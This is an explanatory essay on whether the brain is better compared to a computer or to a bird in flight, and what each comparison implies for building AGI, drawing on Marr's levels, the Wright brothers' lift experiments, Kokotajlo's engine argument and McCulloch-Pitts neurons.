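# Is the brain more like a computer than intelligence is like flight, and what would that mean for building AI?

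## What is being compared, and what is supposed to follow?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The human brain is the standard example of that breadth, so anyone building AGI has to decide how closely to study the brain and how much of it to copy. Two comparisons guide much of the discussion, and they lead toward different answers.

The flight comparison likens AI to an aeroplane and the brain to a bird. Aeroplanes can fly faster than any bird without feathers or flapping, so perhaps AI can become generally intelligent without working like a brain. In the computer comparison, the brain and a computer are two kinds of computer, roughly as a phone and a laptop are. People who favour this comparison think the flight comparison understates how much brains and computers have in common, since many scientists regard the brain as a kind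 of computer, while nobody regards a bird as a kind of aeroplane. If those scientists are right, neuroscientists and AI engineers are working on machines of the same broad type.

*When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (Banerjee, 2025) is a recent and fairly full statement of the flight comparison. Banerjee argues that human thought is shaped by slow neurons, a tight energy budget and limited memory, and that engineers who don't face those limits have no obvious reason to copy the habits they produce. Banerjee's examples are AlphaGo (a program that plays the board game Go), GPT-style language models and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins). These examples are awkward because all three use artificial neural networks, whose inventors took the idea from nerve cells, so whether they count as aeroplanes or as mechanical birds depends on how detailed the comparison with the brain is. Banerjee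 concedes that the analogy may mislead for a different reason, which is that physicists understand the laws of flight well, whereas intelligence depends on goals, values and contexts.

*Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016), a reply to the psychologist Robert Epstein, also uses flight, but on the other side of the dispute. It opens with an invented conversation in which one speaker hears of a flying machine, asks what kind of feathers it has, and concludes that it cannot fly because it has none. The conversation is a criticism of people who deny that the brain is a computer because it lacks a computer's familiar parts. This is compatible with Banerjee's lesson, since both rest on the idea that two things can do the same job by different means. An engineer cannot tell from that idea alone how much to copy.

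### Neurons, networks and algorithms

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives chemical signals from other neurons. When these signals excite it enough, it sends an electrical pulse down a long fibre, and the far end of the fibre releases chemicals onto the next cells. The junction where one neuron passes its signal to another is called a synapse. The human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*. The brain learns in large part by strengthening some connections and weakening others, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949.

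An artificial neural network is a program based on this outline and made up of many simple units. A unit with inputs x₁, …, xₙ multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function f to the sum, giving the output f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). A common choice of f returns zero when the sum is negative and otherwise returns the sum unchanged. The output becomes an input to other units. A computer sets the weights through training, in which it runs the network on many examples, measures the error in the output and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The standard method for calculating these adjustments is backpropagation, which traces the error back through the network from output to input.

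The neural network in an AI system exists only as arithmetic on silicon chips, as Quanta Magazine points out, and has no physical connections of its own. So someone could compare a neuron with either the network's artificial units, which are software, or the chips' transistors, which are hardware.

An algorithm is a finite recipe that can be followed mechanically to get an answer. *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* (Richards and Lillicrap, 2022) uses long division as its example. Computation, in the broad sense, is the rule-governed transformation of states that stand for something. In a shop till, voltage patterns stand for prices, and the till turns the patterns for two prices into the pattern for their total. Part of the dispute is whether brains compute in this sense or a stricter one.

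### The argument in steps

The case for preferring the computer comparison goes like this:

1. Birds and aeroplanes produce the same physical effect, lift, by different mechanisms.
2. For that reason, detailed knowledge of the bird's mechanism was of limited use to the people who designed aeroplanes.
3. Brains compute, and so do the machines that run AI.
4. Different materials can carry out the same computation. (Philosophers call this medium independence.)
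5. So a machine could in principle run whatever algorithms a brain runs.
6. Therefore knowledge of brains should carry over to AI more directly than knowledge of birds carried over to aeroplanes.

This is a reconstruction, since different authors have defended the parts and none seems to have set out the whole. Marcus (2015) comes closest in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*. He writes that aeroplanes may not fly like birds, but the same forces of lift and drag act on both, and that there is likewise no reason to think brains are exempt from the laws of computation. However, he hopes mainly for a better neuroscience. He wants researchers to find the brain's basic operations (for building sequences, retrieving memories and routing information) and use them as the missing link between neurons and behaviour. He does not say that AI engineers should copy those operations.

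Richards and Lillicrap argue that the brain literally is a computer, as computer scientists define the term, and that much of the theory of computation therefore applies to it. They say this connection has led to insights into the brain and advances in AI.

Premise 2 is a historical claim and can be challenged on historical grounds. The philosophical argument depends mostly on premises 4 and 5. To see why, suppose an engineer learned exactly how a pigeon's muscles drive its wingbeat. To use that knowledge, the engineer would have to build something that contracts, folds and twists as the wing does. Now suppose a neuroscientist worked out the exact procedure by which the pigeon's brain finds the way home. A programmer could write that procedure as code and run it on an existing machine, without building any new parts. This difference seems to me to be the disadvantage of mechanical flight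 as a model for AI, and it is the best argument for the computer comparison.

The step from 5 to 6 is weaker, because two things can both compute and have little else in common. A payroll program and a chess program both run on computers, but people don't learn to program chess by studying payroll software. Reaching 6 also requires that people can find out what the brain's algorithms are, and that those algorithms offer something AI engineers haven't already found. Neither follows from the fact that brains compute.

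### Four conclusions

People draw at least four different conclusions from the idea that brains compute:

- The possibility claim: because brains compute, a computer could in principle have general intelligence.
- The scale claim: the brain's computing power indicates how much computing power AGI needs.
- The transfer claim: engineers can put what they learn about the brain's algorithms directly to use in AI.
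- The necessity claim: AGI will have to compute in much the way a brain does.

All four claims depend on premise 3. Built In's *Is the Human Brain a Computer?* considers what would follow without it. If the brain produced intelligent behaviour without computing it, we could learn nothing from the existence of brains about how hard intelligence is to compute, and AGI on digital computers "could be any level of difficulty". The article treats this argument as interesting but does not ultimately accept it. Beyond their shared premise, one can accept some of the four claims without the others, and writers combine them in different ways.

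The possibility claim is the weakest, but it is still disputed. The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* argues against it using the examples of fire and flight. It says that AGI researchers expect a computed model of a natural thing to be the thing itself, which has no precedent in science. It recommends building artificial brain tissue that uses the physics of real brains. The article therefore denies that computing is enough and demands a closer resemblance to the brain than the necessity claim does. Mahoney (2019) answered a similar argument in an email exchange, *'Kaput' birds, it's the Turtle*. The other writer had drawn up three columns, with entries such as "bird, airplane, computer chip". Mahoney replied that there should be only two, since engineers developed aeroplanes without any computer simulation. The brain belongs with the bird, and the computer belongs with the aeroplane.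 This matters because it treats the computer as a machine that does the job, not a model of one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, leans towards the scale claim but rejects the necessity claim. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he argues that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build. Evolution typically produces things with these qualities even when a simple, wasteful design would serve human purposes about as well, and he cites birds and aeroplanes as a precedent. He also thinks it reasonable to use the size of a human brain and the length of a human lifetime of learning as a yardstick, though he calls the evidence for this weak. These views are compatible, because a goose's weight and muscle power give some indication of the effort flight takes, even to a designer who doesn't intend to build a flapping wing.

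Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, makes a limited version of the transfer claim. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he uses "brain-inspired" to mean copying the brain's high-level data structures and algorithms, or reinventing them. He does not include spiking neurons, and he sees no sign that chips built to imitate neurons will matter for AGI. He has grown more sympathetic to the view that brain-inspired AGI is likely, but he treats whether it would be better for humankind than other kinds as a separate question, on which he remains undecided.

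*The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of AI, argues that most facts about birds become irrelevant once you know how aeroplanes fly, and that most facts about neurons become irrelevant once you know how transistors switch. A transistor can be a few atoms wide, so a neuron's firing speed is a poor guide to how fast a transistor can switch. This is persuasive about the brain's parts, but it does not by itself show that the brain's algorithms are irrelevant. It conflicts with Byrnes less than it first appears to, because Byrnes never proposed copying the parts.

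The necessity claim is the strongest. Some views lean toward it, such as Jacob Cannell's 2015 universal learning machine hypothesis, which *A Decade Later* (2025) describes as the proposal that the brain is a general-purpose learning system. But it is easy to confuse the necessity claim with a milder one. According to the description of the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), Byrnes discusses why brain-inspired approaches "might be our most plausible route to AGI", which doesn't imply that they are the only route.

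A definition of AGI can also make the necessity claim true automatically, by requiring AGI to be like the brain. Experts have no agreed definition, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* explains, and one family of definitions in a 2023 Google DeepMind survey relies on an analogy to the human brain. *AI versus the human brain* (Stone, 2024) starts from systems that can tackle a wide range of tasks and immediately restates this as "an AI that could think like a human". If AGI is instead defined by what it can do, the necessity claim needs an argument.

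So someone who thinks a computer could be generally intelligent without working like a brain accepts the possibility claim and rejects the necessity claim. The transfer claim can be true of systems that have nothing to do with AGI. Networks that recognise objects in photographs use a simplified version of what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats, and that borrowing would have been useful even if AGI were impossible. The necessity claim could also be true while the transfer claim is false, because engineers might find the brain's methods by trial and error, years before neuroscientists could describe them.

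### Marr's levels

When two people disagree about whether AI is like a brain, it is worth asking which description of the brain each has in mind. The neuroscientist David Marr provided the usual way of sorting this out. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, distinguishes three levels at which one must understand any information-processing system: what problem it solves and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and what physical parts run the algorithm. (An earlier version, Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four, with a separate level for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms.)

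His example is a cash register. At the top level it does addition, and Marr asks why addition is the right operation for a shop. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should make no difference to the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each pile separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. These are the rules of arithmetic that University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* lists as the rule of zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses:

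a + 0 = a; a + b = b + a; (a + b) + c = a + (b + c); a + (−a) = 0

These conditions don't quite define addition, although Marr says they do, because arithmetic on a clock face, where 11 + 2 = 1, also obeys them. But they do show the purpose of the top level, which is to explain what the machine should do without mentioning digits or wires.

At the middle level, someone has to choose how to write the numbers and what steps to take. To add 27 and 15 in ordinary numerals, you add 7 and 5 to get 12, write 2 and carry 1, then add 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, which gives 42. In binary, the same sum is 11011 + 1111 = 101010. Changing the representation changes the detailed steps but not the problem. The bottom level is the wires and transistors. A child who adds from right to left on paper may be using the same algorithm as the till, with entirely different hardware.

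The scheme fits flight only by extension, since flying is not information processing, but the extension is useful:

| Level | Till and child with pencil | Bird and aeroplane | Brain and AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Same: addition | Same: staying up and moving through air | Overlapping: recognising objects, using language, planning |
| Method | Can be the same: add the last digits first, then carry | Different: flapping wings give both lift and thrust; an aeroplane has fixed wings and a separate engine | Disputed |
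| Physical parts | Different: transistors; a brain, a hand and paper | Different: muscle, bone and feathers; metal and fuel | Different: neurons and synapses; transistors |

The brain can be like a computer in the top row and unlike one in the bottom row. Marr's example from vision is the formula ∇²G ∗ I, which blurs an image I slightly (the G) and then picks out the places where brightness changes sharply, a first step towards finding edges. He believed that part of the retina does roughly this, and Graham Nudd of Hughes Research Laboratories built him a silicon chip that does it too. The formula, the retina and the chip are alike at the most general level of description, but the retina and the chip have very different physical structures.

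The comparison to flight clearly holds for brains and AI in the bottom row of the table, where the parts have nothing in common. It would fail in the middle row if the two turned out to share algorithms. Most of the real disagreement about brains and AI concerns that middle row, as do both the transfer and necessity claims.

Marr used flight to make a point about the top row. In his view, neurons alone can no more explain how we see than feathers alone can explain how a bird stays up, because the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. This complicates the contrast in step 6. If the most transferable lesson from a bird is aerodynamics, then the most transferable lesson from a brain may be a theory of the problems it solves, and at that level the brain has no special advantage over the bird as something to learn from. The advantage has to come from algorithms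 in the middle row that a machine can run directly.

When asked in the closing dialogue of his book whether the levels are independent, Marr answers "Not really". The problem hardly depends on the hardware, but the choice of algorithm does. An ordinary digital computer has a similar number of connections and logic gates, whereas a brain has roughly ten thousand connections for every nerve cell, because biological wiring is easy to make and grows in three dimensions. Medium independence means that a chip could run a method suited to such densely wired tissue, but it might run too slowly to be worth using.

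## What does the history of flight show about copying nature?

Aeroplane designers gave up flapping as a means of propulsion a century before anyone flew under power, but they kept the bird's wing, and some of them continued to study how birds balanced. The argument for the computer comparison is therefore about half right in assuming that designers got little use out of detailed knowledge of birds.

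### What aviation took from birds and what it dropped

Most early designs were ornithopters, machines with flapping wings. A bird's wing holds the bird up (lift) and drives it forward (thrust) in one motion. In the University of Houston's *The Airplane as a Bird*, the engineer John Lienhard says this combination is far harder to build than it looks, and that copying birds kept people on the ground for a long time.

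In 1799 George Cayley, an English baronet, engraved a silver disc with a design that separated lift from thrust, using a fixed wing for one and paddles for the other. Later designers replaced the paddles with propellers and then jets, but kept lift and thrust separate. Designers therefore dropped flapping, the most conspicuous feature of bird flight, early on.

Builders of flying machines kept the wing. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, studied birds' wings and measured how much lift curved surfaces gave at different angles to the wind. He published the results as tables, which other builders used to work out how large their wings had to be. He also built gliders, which he steered by swinging his body. Wilbur Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to engineers in Chicago, credited Lilienthal with about two thousand glides but estimated that they totaled only about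 five hours in the air over five years. Lilienthal died after a fall in 1896.

News of his death sent Wilbur back to a book on animal movement that he had already read several times. His brother Orville traced their serious interest to a book on birds that they read in 1899, and the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* gives the same account. A foreword to Orville Wright's *How We Made The First Flight* quotes him recalling that the brothers could see nothing in a bird that people could not build on a larger scale, and that if a bird could soar without using its muscles, a person should be able to as well. At this stage they used the bird as proof that flight was possible, and people who accept the possibility claim use the brain in the same way.

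In the Chicago lecture, Wilbur divided the difficulties of flight into wings, engines, and balancing and steering. He thought builders had already partly solved the first two. A machine weighing 8,000 pounds (evidently Hiram Maxim's, which ran in 1894) had lifted itself off the ground and reached 30 to 40 miles an hour, but nobody could balance or steer it.

The Wright brothers used wing warping, in which the pilot twisted the wings so that one end met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The steeper end produced more lift and rose, so the pilot could level the machine or tip it into a turn. In the trials of 1900 this worked much better than shifting the pilot's body. Wilbur had noticed buzzards twisting the tips of their wings to right themselves after a gust, so this may be the best example of borrowing from a bird. However, he thought of a way to build it while twisting a cardboard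 box.

It is uncertain how much the Wright brothers learned by watching birds. *Orville Wright*, an online collection of his sayings, quotes him as saying that learning to fly from a bird was like learning magic from a magician, because you notice the trick only when you already know what to look for. The collection is a second-hand source, but Wilbur said something similar in Chicago. He thought a bird balances so well that people don't see it doing anything until they try to imitate it, and he said that anyone who really wanted to learn had to get on a machine and try it.

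Lienhard adds that designers at first left vertical tails off aeroplanes because birds have none. But not every early mistake came from imitating birds. The Wrights left them off because, as Wilbur told the engineers, he and Orville had studied tails and decided they weren't worth the trouble. They changed their minds in 1902 and put a vertical tail on that year's glider.

### The wrong number in the lift formula

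The Wrights designed their first gliders with a formula they had inherited, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* gives in this form:

L = C × K × S × V²

L is the lift in pounds, S is the area of the wing in square feet and V is its speed through the air in miles per hour. C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air, and the brothers took its value from Lilienthal's tables. K is a coefficient of air pressure credited to John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century engineer who worked on windmills. Its accepted value was 0.005.

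The Wright brothers' first gliders produced less lift than they expected. According to the tables, the 1900 machine, with 165 square feet of wing, should have stayed up at an angle of 3° in a wind of about 21 miles an hour. With a man on board, it needed a wind of about 25 miles an hour and an angle closer to 20°. For 1901 the brothers nearly doubled the wing area and curved the wings as deeply as Lilienthal had. According to NASA, the new glider produced only a third of the lift that his data predicted.

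Either C, from Lilienthal's tables, or K, Smeaton's coefficient, could have been wrong. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to the glider builder from October 1901, discusses Chanute's information that experimenters had got 0.005 for K in natural wind and 0.003 in still air. To settle the matter, the brothers built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan at one end. *Kitty Hawk in a Box* describes how they used an old grinder and scraps of wood, and made balances from hacksaw blades and wire. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they tested 38 model wings, each at 45 angles. By mid-December they had found to their surprise that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct, while Smeaton's coefficient was wrong.

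Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers* says instead that the wind tunnel proved Lilienthal's calculations incorrect. The two accounts may be compatible. NASA notes that Lilienthal also used the 0.005 coefficient, and multiplying his good tables by that incorrect value would have overestimated lift.

The brothers' own value for K was about 0.0033. Using it lowers the predicted lift by a third, but the 1901 glider had fallen short by two-thirds. The rest of the shortfall probably came from the outline of the wings, which were shorter and broader than the wing Lilienthal had measured. In the tunnel, the brothers also found that his curve was inefficient, and they replaced it with a better one. From then on they chose their wing shapes by measurement, whether or not any bird had similar wings.

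### One law for birds and aeroplanes

Engineers now write the lift formula like this:

L = ½ρv²SC

L is the lift in newtons, ρ is the density of the air in kilograms per cubic metre, v is the speed of the wing through the air in metres per second, and S is the wing's area in square metres. C, the lift coefficient, has no units and depends mainly on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The old K included air density, so it was right at only one altitude. NASA notes that this didn't matter for the Wrights, because their early machines couldn't climb high enough.

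The 1903 Flyer, the brothers' first powered aeroplane, makes a good worked example. Orville put its weight with the pilot at 750 to 800 pounds. The lower figure is 340 kilograms, which gravity pulls down with a force of about 3,340 newtons. The usual figure for its wing area is 510 square feet, or 47.4 square metres. On the first flight it moved through the air at about 31 miles an hour, or 13.7 metres per second, and most of that was headwind. Air at sea level has a density of about 1.23. In level flight lift equals weight, so:

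C = 3,340 ÷ (½ × 1.23 × 13.7² × 47.4) ≈ 0.61

At 800 pounds, the lift coefficient, C, is 0.65. A gently curved wing reaches values like these at a modest angle. The same calculation gives 0.68 for a gliding bird at the same speed, using made-up but realistic figures of 2 kilograms and a quarter of a square metre of wing. The equation has no term for feathers or muscle, so an engineer who has measured C for a wooden wing can design with it and ignore the rest of the bird.

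Lift also grows with the square of the speed. A wing that moves twice as fast can carry the same load with a quarter of the area, so a designer with a powerful engine can use wings that would be too small for a bird of the same weight.

The equation is simplest for a fixed wing. A flapping wing changes speed and angle throughout each stroke, and Kokotajlo quotes a history of ornithopters that calls a comprehensive theory of flapping an unsolved problem. So people built working aeroplanes without fully understanding how birds fly.

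They also built parts that no bird has, such as the propeller. Orville describes looking in library books for a theory of ships' propellers and finding only rules of thumb, which did not carry over to air. The brothers reasoned that a propeller is a wing travelling in a spiral, and after a couple of months of argument they could design one. This seems to me the best evidence in the story for Marr's point about feathers and aerodynamics, because copying a bird's wing feather by feather could not have produced a propeller.

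### Kokotajlo's argument from engines

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay uses the invention of flight to argue about when powerful AI will arrive. It presents the same dialogue twice, between Shorty, who expects such AI soon, and Longs, who doesn't.

| Speaker | About AI, in 2021 | About flying machines, in the late 1800s |
|---|---|---|
| Shorty | Brains are giant neural networks, so giant neural networks should give us human-level AI. | Birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so winged machines that paddle should fly. |
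| Longs | Brains don't seem to learn by backpropagation, and details finer than the wiring may matter. | Birds flap, and the movement of air between their feathers may matter. |
| Shorty | Size and training time are what count. Once networks match a brain on both, the rest should take a few years. | Engine power and weight are what count. Once engines match bird muscle, the rest should take a few years. |
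| Longs | Nobody knows what counts. Brains learn from less data, and we can't say why. | Nobody knows what counts. Birds soar without flapping and steer without crashing, and we can't say how. |

In both versions, Longs also argues that engineers shouldn't expect to succeed quickly, because evolution needed billions of generations. Longs was wrong about flight. Kokotajlo had guessed that the key variable was the ratio of power to weight, and he confirmed with a quick search that the Flyer's engine came close to bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for engines across the period. They show that the ratio improved over time and that the first flights came at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but the decade in which it was invented depended on engines.

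Kokotajlo acknowledges gaps in these data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and Kokotajlo guesses that about half of that weight wasn't engine. The line for bird muscle comes from one species. He doubts that these gaps change the picture, and he is probably right about the trend, since the improvement was so large. Introducing Wilbur's lecture in 1901, Chanute said that the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier, and that steam engines were now down to 10 and gas engines to between 12½ and 15.

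But the Wrights could have flown with a worse engine than theirs. Orville says that they asked manufacturers for 8 horsepower within 200 pounds, which is 25 pounds per horsepower. The engine they ended up building gave 12 horsepower for 179 pounds, or about 15, which was nothing special by Chanute's account. They could ask for so little because the power a machine needs depends on its design:

P = Wv ÷ (eR)

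P is the engine's power, W is the machine's weight and v is its speed. R is the ratio of lift to drag, and e is the fraction of the engine's power that becomes useful thrust. The Flyer's engine produced twelve horsepower, or about 8,950 watts, so eR had to be at least 5.1. If the wings and propellers together had been half as efficient, the brothers would have needed twice the power. So there was no fixed power-to-weight ratio at which flight became possible, and matching bird muscle is at best a rough marker of the date.

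In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience needs engineers*, a neuroscientist who works in an engineering department goes further and argues that wing design, above all the surfaces that steer and steady an aircraft, is more fundamental to powered flight than propulsion. Rockets, after all, had plenty of propulsion for centuries. Maxim's machine fits this view, because it had enough power to leave the ground but was useless without control. White (2025), in *What If Bicycles Held the Secret to Human Flight?*, begins with Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution preparing to launch his aeroplane over the Potomac on 8 December 1903. Its engine produced about 52 horsepower and weighed roughly 200 pounds, nearly four times the Wrights' power-to-weight ratio, but the machine dropped into the river nine days before the Wrights flew. Historians disagree about whether a weak frame or the launching gear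 was to blame, so the crash isn't a clean test of control.

These cases show that a good engine was not enough. They do less to weaken the claim about the decade, since only nine years separate Maxim's machine from the Flyer, whereas Cayley's fixed wing had lacked an engine since 1799. Kokotajlo also thinks that power makes the remaining problems easier, because a crude design would work with engines a hundred times stronger. His example was a U-shaped craft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. A low centre of gravity wouldn't do that, as he later admitted. The mistake is small, but it concerns stability, which Wilbur said was the problem that remained once you had wings and an engine.

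### When a missing feature counts

The more general part of Kokotajlo's essay is about what we may infer from the brain's impressive features. In terms of probability, call H the hypothesis that a simple design would be enough for powerful AI, and E the observation that the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. Seeing E should change the odds on H by this factor:

P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H)

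Kokotajlo in effect claims that the factor is close to 1, and he gives several reasons to expect a complicated brain in either case. A larger brain uses more energy and makes birth harder. A longer childhood gives predators more chances, so it helps to have some behaviour built in as instinct. Evolution tries out millions of individuals anyway, so clever refinements are easy to find. And much of the brain's complexity may serve to make the animal pursue survival and offspring, without making it more capable.

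From this he draws a test. Suppose someone points to a feature X that brains have and AI lacks. X counts against the early arrival of transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did) only if:

1. such AI probably needs X; and
2. engineers probably won't find a way to supply X soon after they have networks of sufficient size and training time.

A critic in 1895 could have correctly pointed out that birds use far less energy than any machine, and that nobody knew how to control a machine in the air. Efficiency fails the first condition because aeroplanes turned out not to need a bird's efficiency, and control fails the second because the Wrights worked it out within a few years. Kokotajlo accepts that some features might meet both conditions, and he sketches how an argument based on the brain's ability to learn from little data would have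 to work.

I think the test is sound, and it lets us dismiss many lists of things that brains do and computers don't. But the second condition rests on the assumption that size and training time are the key variables, which Kokotajlo says in a footnote he hasn't argued for. We know in hindsight that power-to-weight mattered for flight. Kokotajlo would like to see a study of other inventions that had a model in nature. Flight may also be an unusually easy case, because insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved it separately, whereas human-level intelligence has appeared once.

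### Four replies to "planes don't flap"

Several writers have objected to the argument that AI researchers can ignore the brain because aeroplane designers ignored birds. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) make two objections in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. The first is that the pioneers of aviation did study birds. This is true of Lilienthal and the Wrights, although Orville's remark about the magician suggests that studying birds was less useful than it sounds. The second is that aeronautical engineers don't aim at "bird-level" flight, whereas many AI researchers aim at human-level intelligence. If engineers wanted a machine that could fly through thick forest and land gently on a branch, they would be wise to look closely at how birds do it.

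This is a good reply to anyone who thinks airliners have made birds obsolete. But it doesn't establish the necessity claim, because a machine can do what a bird does without working like one. Small four-rotor drones, for example, can hover and fly between trees without flapping. Zador and colleagues ask only that engineers pay attention to animals, which seems reasonable for abilities at which animals are still far ahead.

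George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, finds it ironic that people cite fixed wings as a reason to ignore biology, because the idea that flight doesn't require flapping came from watching eagles soar. Orville Wright's recollection about soaring birds gives this some support. George also includes a comic strip in which a researcher who takes no inspiration from birds optimises for a numerical target for flight and ends up with a catapult, which is useful and does send things through the air.

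George had in mind programs like the one that played the video game Breakout at a "human level" and then did much worse when his team changed the brightness of the screen. He wanted researchers to reserve "human level" for systems that learn from few examples, cope with conditions unlike their training, and handle new tasks. Today's language models take on a far wider range of tasks than that program did, so the catapult comparison fits them less well than it fit the AI of 2017. The cartoon is mainly a warning about badly chosen targets, and a researcher could see that a catapult can't steer, and choose a better target, without knowing bird anatomy.

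In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares AI research to flight, but places human-level intelligence on the Moon. In his analogy, research from 1956 onwards got people into the air in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning (the training of large neural networks) then supplied an engine with enough power for its weight. He expects the resulting aeroplanes to transform the world, but improving them won't get anyone to the Moon, because that takes rockets, which work on different principles. We also don't know how hard the problem is, which in the analogy is the depth of our "gravity well". On a planet twice the Earth's width, with twice the gravity, chemical rockets might not get anyone into orbit.

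Brooks says he had his beliefs first and looked for an analogy afterwards. The analogy illustrates his view clearly but gives no independent reason to hold it. It also leaves room for the opposite view, because if we don't know how deep the well is, it might be shallow enough for wings. Kokotajlo and Brooks both compare progress in neural networks to the engine that made flight possible, but they reach opposite conclusions about how near human-level AI is. They disagree about whether human-level AI is more like Kitty Hawk or the Moon, and facts about aviation can't settle that.

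Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, objects to expecting a machine to work because it resembles something that does. Inventors built flapping machines because birds flap, and the machines stayed on the ground. Two things can be alike in some respects and behave quite differently. He applies this to neural networks, whose resemblance to a brain he considers very superficial. He says the Wrights could calculate, without mentioning birds, that their aeroplane would fly. Orville's account supports at least the claim about calculation, since the brothers felt able, after their 1902 glider, to predict how a new machine would perform before they built it.

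Yudkowsky is right that resembling a bird doesn't keep a machine in the air. But an explanation of why a machine flies can leave out how its builders found the design. The Wrights' calculations used figures measured on curved wings, and Lilienthal had studied curved wings because birds have them. Engineers can use an analogy to choose what to try first, as long as they then test it. Yudkowsky's objection also applies to the computer comparison. Brains and laptops both compute, but that supports conclusions about AI only if someone can say what computation they share and show that it produces intelligence.

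### What flight has that intelligence lacks

We know what the flight of birds and aeroplanes has in common. Both stay up because air pushes on their wings. Anyone can measure this push with a balance, and a single equation relates it to speed, wing area and air density. The Wrights didn't need a complete theory to use this knowledge. They couldn't derive the equation's coefficient, C, from first principles, so they measured it in a wooden wind tunnel. They knew what to measure, and they could tell within weeks which of two published numbers was wrong.

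AI researchers, by contrast, have many tests but no agreed definition of general intelligence, and no test measures something as central to intelligence as lift is to flight. They also have no equation that takes measurements from either a brain or a program. An engineer can calculate in newtons how a difference between two wings changes their lift, but nobody can yet calculate how much a difference between a brain and a neural network, for instance in how they learn, affects intelligence.

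Marcus suggested that the laws of computation might play the role for intelligence that lift and drag play for flight. These laws limit what any computer can do, including the brain if it is one, but they apply as strictly to a pocket calculator as to a person. To learn more from the comparison, we need to know which kind of computer the brain is supposed to be.

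## In what sense is the brain a computer?

The brain is a computer by some definitions but not others. Some are about what a machine could calculate, some about how people give it instructions, and others about what its inner states stand for. We can learn very little about AI from most of these definitions, even when the brain clearly meets them.

### What a Turing machine is

A function assigns one output to each input, as squaring assigns 49 to 7. Computer scientists call a function computable if some algorithm gives the right output for every input. To prove that a function has no algorithm, mathematicians needed an exact definition of "algorithm", and in 1936 Alan Turing provided one by describing an imaginary machine.

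A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. At each step, the symbol under the head and the machine's internal state determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Suppose the tape holds a number written as a row of strokes, with the head on the leftmost one. The machine can add one with two instructions: if the square holds a stroke, move right; if it is blank, write a stroke and stop. With a longer table, a machine can do long division.

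Turing also described a universal machine. Its tape holds a description of another Turing machine and that machine's input, and the universal machine computes what the other machine would write. A laptop does much the same when it loads a program, although its memory is finite.

Alonzo Church independently arrived at a different definition that turned out to cover the same functions. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any "effective" method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a method is effective if it has a finite number of exact instructions, it reaches its result in a finite number of steps, and a person could carry it out with only paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "effective" began as an informal idea, but later attempts to make the idea precise have led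 to the same functions.

Some functions are not computable. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The Church-Turing thesis is about what a clerk can do by following instructions, so it leaves open whether everything a brain does amounts to following instructions.

### A network that computes "exclusive or"

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts applied logic to nerve cells in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They started from the idea that a neuron either fires or doesn't, so its state at a given moment resembles a statement that is either true or false. Their idealised neuron is a threshold unit. In the usual modern version, it adds up its weighted inputs, like any unit in an artificial neural network, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches its threshold and 0 otherwise.

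"Exclusive or" is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two switches at either end of a staircase control a lamp in this way. A single threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ can't compute it, because it would have to satisfy all of these conditions:

0 < θ; w₁ ≥ θ; w₂ ≥ θ; w₁ + w₂ < θ

If both weights are at least θ, their sum is at least 2θ. That is more than θ, since θ is positive, so the last condition fails. Three units can do it:

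- A receives x and y, each with weight 1, and has threshold 1. It fires if at least one input is on.
- B receives x and y, each with weight 1, and has threshold 2. It fires only if both inputs are on.
- C receives A with weight 1 and B with weight −1, and has threshold 1. It gives the network's output.

| x | y | x + y | A | B | A − B | C (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
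| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

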